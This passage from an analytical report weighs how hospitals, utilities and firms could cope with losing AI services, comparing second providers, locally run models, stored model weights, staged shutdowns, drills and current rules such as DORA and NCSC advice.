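Such a limit costs little if a fallback is cheap. Suppose an AI system would save a hospital $3 million a year. If the fallback costs $1 million a year, the hospital still gains $2 million. If it costs $4 million, the system would lose money overall, so the hospital has to give it up and forgo the $3 million saving. A strict limit could also lead to more deaths if the AI did the job more safely than people. It is also hard to enforce, because dependence can grow through many small changes that nobody reviews together, such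 as leaving one vacancy unfilled each year.

### Keeping some AI running

An organisation can instead try to make sure it always has some AI, most simply by signing up with a second provider. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio recommends this in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, and Darren Guccione of Keeper Security advises firms to start by listing the AI models their important processes rely on. Both work for companies that sell security products, but such a list is easy to make and useful whoever recommends it. Guccione thinks smaller firms are at greater risk because they are likely to depend on the same few models.

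The main cost of a second provider is testing. A prompt that works well with one model may produce a different format or more mistakes with another, so a firm has to repeat its tests whenever either model changes. If only one provider fails, the firm can switch to the other within minutes.

A second provider gives much less protection if it shares equipment with the first. Suppose each provider is down 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their failures are unrelated, both will be down together for about 13 minutes a year. If a tenth of each provider's downtime comes from a data centre they share, this rises to more than four hours, about 20 times as long. The outage of 3 September 2026 may have been an example. A customer therefore needs to ask where each provider's chips are, though the providers may refuse to answer.

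Limited capacity is another weakness. A backup provider can sell the same spare chips to many customers if they need them at different times. Suppose it has enough chips for 10 hospitals and sells standby contracts to 100, and each hospital expects to need the service on 1% of days. On an average day, one hospital uses it. But if all 100 rely on the same main provider and that provider fails, 90 hospitals get nothing. A hospital could pay much more for chips reserved for its sole use, or a government could decide beforehand which customers are served first.

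Two providers can also be subject to the same government. A second American provider would be little help to a foreign hospital if the United States restricted exports of all advanced models.

Running an open-weight model on local computers avoids many of these problems. The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has four levels of network restriction for containing agents, and at the strictest the agent uses a locally hosted model and has no outside connection, according to Turner in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. The same setup would keep working if a provider closed or a cable broke.

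A server that can run one of the largest open-weight models may cost several hundred thousand dollars, and it needs electricity, repairs and people who understand it. A small hospital might share one with its neighbours or use a smaller model for a few essential tasks. Hugging Face has shown that a local model can take over real security work at short notice. But a local model is no help in a blackout without a generator, or under a law that bans all advanced AI. If most organisations chose the same open-weight model, a flaw in it could affect them all.

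Storing copies of a model's parameters is the cheapest precaution. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a single hard drive. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the parameters of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists, and called this a "low-cost first step". The promise also covers future models that the company uses heavily in-house.

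Running the models is much more expensive. Anthropic says the cost of keeping them available rises roughly in proportion to their number. According to its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, and to developers on request. It did not promise to do the same for other models. The case shows that a retired model can be kept in service, which is easier than restoring one after years in storage.

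Anthropic's reasons for committing to preserve model weights included research, users' attachment to particular models and the possible welfare of the models themselves, but not protecting essential services. The commitment doesn't include restoration tests or copies outside the company, and it would lapse if Anthropic went out of business. A reader commenting on the blog post *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* suggested restarting old models occasionally, but noted that this would cost more if reinstalling the necessary software was difficult.

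A useful archive would therefore also contain that software, a description of the chips it needs and instructions that engineers can read without AI. An independent organisation could keep a copy in another country, although each extra copy increases the risk of theft. Even a perfect archive would do little in the first week of a loss, but it would help people rebuild later and make a shutdown reversible.

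### Notice and staged shutdown

Advance notice can greatly reduce the harm from a deliberate shutdown of an AI system, as in the ambulance example. A provider might give customers several months to leave a model that it plans to retire. In a more urgent case, it could first cut off customers who can wait, and leave hospitals and utilities until last. Apart from the risk of delaying the shutdown, the main burden is planning.

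Stopping an agent does not undo what it has done. An opinion article in Gulf News gives the example of an agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system. After stopping the agent, staff still need to find out whether the payment went through and whether they can cancel it. The article recommends deciding beforehand who may stop a system and who may approve its restart, since restarting too early could repeat the original fault.

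OpenAI's rule for its most severe alerts is to pause the activity unless staff can show within 30 minutes of being called that the alert is false. A hospital could not retrain anyone in half an hour, so it would need a fallback already in place. Jackson proposes that data centre operators be able to identify and stop one customer's AI system without closing the whole building. This would help because fewer bystanders would lose their services.

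In a 2026 survey by the software company Kiteworks, cited by ITPro, 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals said their organisation had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. Kiteworks sells security products, so it has an interest in the result. But an organisation that has never tried to stop an agent has probably not tried to work without one either.

### Which measures to buy first

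The table ranks the measures by how much protection they offer for their cost. The ratings are judgements for a typical essential service. The "all advanced AI stops" scenario assumes that power and ordinary computers still work.

| Rank | Measure | Cost | One provider fails | All advanced AI stops | Power fails too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Regular drills without AI | Low | Helps | Helps | Helps a little |
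| 2 | Manual or simpler automatic mode | Low if equipment and staff remain, otherwise high | Helps | Helps | Helps if it needs no power |
| 3 | Larger stocks of essentials | Moderate | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| 4 | Notice and staged shutdown | Low | Rarely helps | Helps if the stop is deliberate | No help |
| 5 | Stored parameters and documentation | Very low | Rarely helps | Helps with rebuilding | Helps with later rebuilding |
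| 6 | Limits on handing work to AI | Low to very high | Helps | Helps | Helps a little |
| 7 | Second provider | Low to moderate | Helps if independent | No help | No help |
| 8 | Locally run model | Moderate to high | Helps | Helps only if it escapes the cause | Helps only with its own power |

Drills come first because they make other measures more reliable. An organisation with a second provider and a large stock may still find during a drill that nobody has the password to the old ordering system. Drills also help it decide where to spend more money. If staff can do 95% of the work without AI, a small stock may be enough, but if they can do only 20%, the organisation needs a better fallback.

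The order would differ for other users. A software company that can survive a week's delay might want only a second provider, because the failure of one provider is by far its most likely loss. A water company should put its simpler mode first. Limits on handing work to AI rank low because of their cost today, but would become more valuable if AI took over work that people could not do at all.

### What current rules require

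The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. At least once a year, these firms must test their plans for keeping computer systems running. They also need tested plans for leaving the suppliers that support their critical functions. The rules can cover AI services, but a bank could satisfy them by switching to another AI provider and would not have to show that its staff could work without AI.

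Britain's regime for critical third parties requires important suppliers to test regularly whether they could keep providing their services through a severe disruption. One of the four cloud companies designated so far could show that its AI service would survive the loss of a data centre without anyone finding out what its customers would do if the service stopped. Separate British rules require banks to keep their important services within set limits during severe disruptions, so a bank that relied heavily on AI might have to consider losing it.

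On 20 August 2026 the NCSC published a blog post with interim advice on AI agents, which formal guidance will replace, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC wants organisations to be able to halt agents immediately, if necessary by cutting their links to the computers that run the model. It also suggests running early experiments during office hours, when more people are available to supervise. The advice does not require staff to rehearse doing the agents' work after a shutdown.

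| Rule or commitment | Who it covers | What it requires | Explicit test without AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | EU financial firms and their critical technology suppliers | Yearly tests of continuity plans, tested exit plans | No |
| Britain's regime for critical third parties | Four cloud companies so far | Tests of whether they can keep services running | No |
| NCSC interim advice | Organisations that run AI agents, voluntarily | Ability to halt agents at once | No |
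| Anthropic's preservation commitment | Anthropic, voluntarily | Keeping model parameters | No |

EU regulators could cheaply check how well financial firms would cope with losing all advanced AI, because the Digital Operational Resilience Act already requires yearly tests. They would only have to add this scenario and ask firms to report how much work they could still do. The kill-switch bills in the United States would leave this unchecked, since they focus mainly on whether developers can stop a system.

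### Would firms and countries pay for resilience themselves?

Jackson argues that resilience can be a competitive advantage. Following earlier RAND work, he describes competition over AI as five races, including those to develop the technology, adopt it and use it for military power. He thinks governments pay too much attention to the sprint to build advanced AI and too little to the marathon that follows, in which countries accumulate its benefits. Drawing on Perrow, he expects accidents to be a normal part of that marathon. The winner would be whoever gained most after losses from accidents and disruption.

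In his illustration, a runner-up gets advanced AI later than the winner but has 5% lower costs from accidents. Suppose AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year and costs the winner 90. The winner gains 10 a year, while the runner-up has costs of 85.5 and gains 14.5. If the runner-up starts five years later, its total gain overtakes the winner's about 16 years after the winner started. If the winner's costs are instead 103, it loses 3 a year, while the runner-up has costs of 97.85 and gains a little over 2.

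The result depends on costs being nearly as large as benefits. If accidents cost the winner only 20 a year, it gains 80 and the runner-up gains 81, so the runner-up would need about 405 years to catch up. The illustration also omits the cost of resilience. In the first case, measures that cost 4.5 a year would cancel the advantage. Jackson's argument is therefore strongest when AI accidents are frequent and expensive, and he acknowledges that resilience matters less if they are rare.

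Jackson has a better argument for measures that help with many kinds of trouble. A city can use manual controls without first knowing whether an AI system failed by accident or was attacked by an enemy. Better defences against disease would be useful even if nobody ever used AI to create a pathogen. Jackson is mainly concerned with AI systems that misbehave, but many of these precautions also protect people if AI is shut down or lost.

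The opposing argument is that a fallback costs money every day and a competitor can go without one. Suppose a fallback that prevents all the harm from losing AI would cost a food distributor 2% of its revenue each year. Each year there is a 10% chance of losing AI, which would cost the firm 5% of its annual revenue and cost its customers and others eight times as much. The fallback would save the firm only 0.5% of its revenue a year on average, so the firm won't buy it. But it would save everyone else another 4%, so it is well worth buying for society as a whole.

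Economists call harm that falls on others an externality. Jackson borrows the term "security externality" from researchers who studied terrorism after the 11 September 2001 attacks, and cites the CrowdStrike failure as a case of one firm's error spreading to its customers. He also describes a weakest-link problem. If a delivery needs ten firms, and nine of them each have an 80% chance of working through a loss of AI, a working fallback at the tenth firm is enough to complete the delivery only about 13% of the time. If the other nine were each 99% reliable, it would be enough about 91% of the time. Each firm therefore has more reason to prepare if it knows that the others will.

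A rule could provide that assurance and stop firms from undercutting those that prepare. The government could also pay part of the cost. For the distributor, a subsidy of a little over 1.5% of revenue would make the fallback worth buying, and other people would gain 4%. Jackson lists further options from earlier debates about terrorism, including tax relief, publicly funded insurance and exemptions from competition law for firms that prepare together. Private insurance can also encourage precautions, but an insurer that can pay for one customer's failure may be unable to pay if all its customers fail at once.

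Opponents have several good objections. Rules raise prices, and the paperwork burdens small firms most. Companies may do only what the law requires, as Adam Thierer feared they would with kill switches, and prepare for inspections rather than emergencies. Domestic rules do not bind foreign competitors. As in Quiggin's criticism of the year-2000 repairs, officials afraid of blame may demand protection for systems that people could simply repair later. Barlet warns that badly designed shutdown rules could themselves cause disruption, but still thinks clear requirements could make firms more willing to adopt AI.

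These objections are much stronger against a rule for every business than against one limited to services whose failure would soon harm people. A law could require a water company to show each year that it can supply its town for a month without advanced AI. The company could choose the cheapest method that works, such as keeping old controllers, hiring extra staff or building larger tanks. Businesses such as florists would be exempt.
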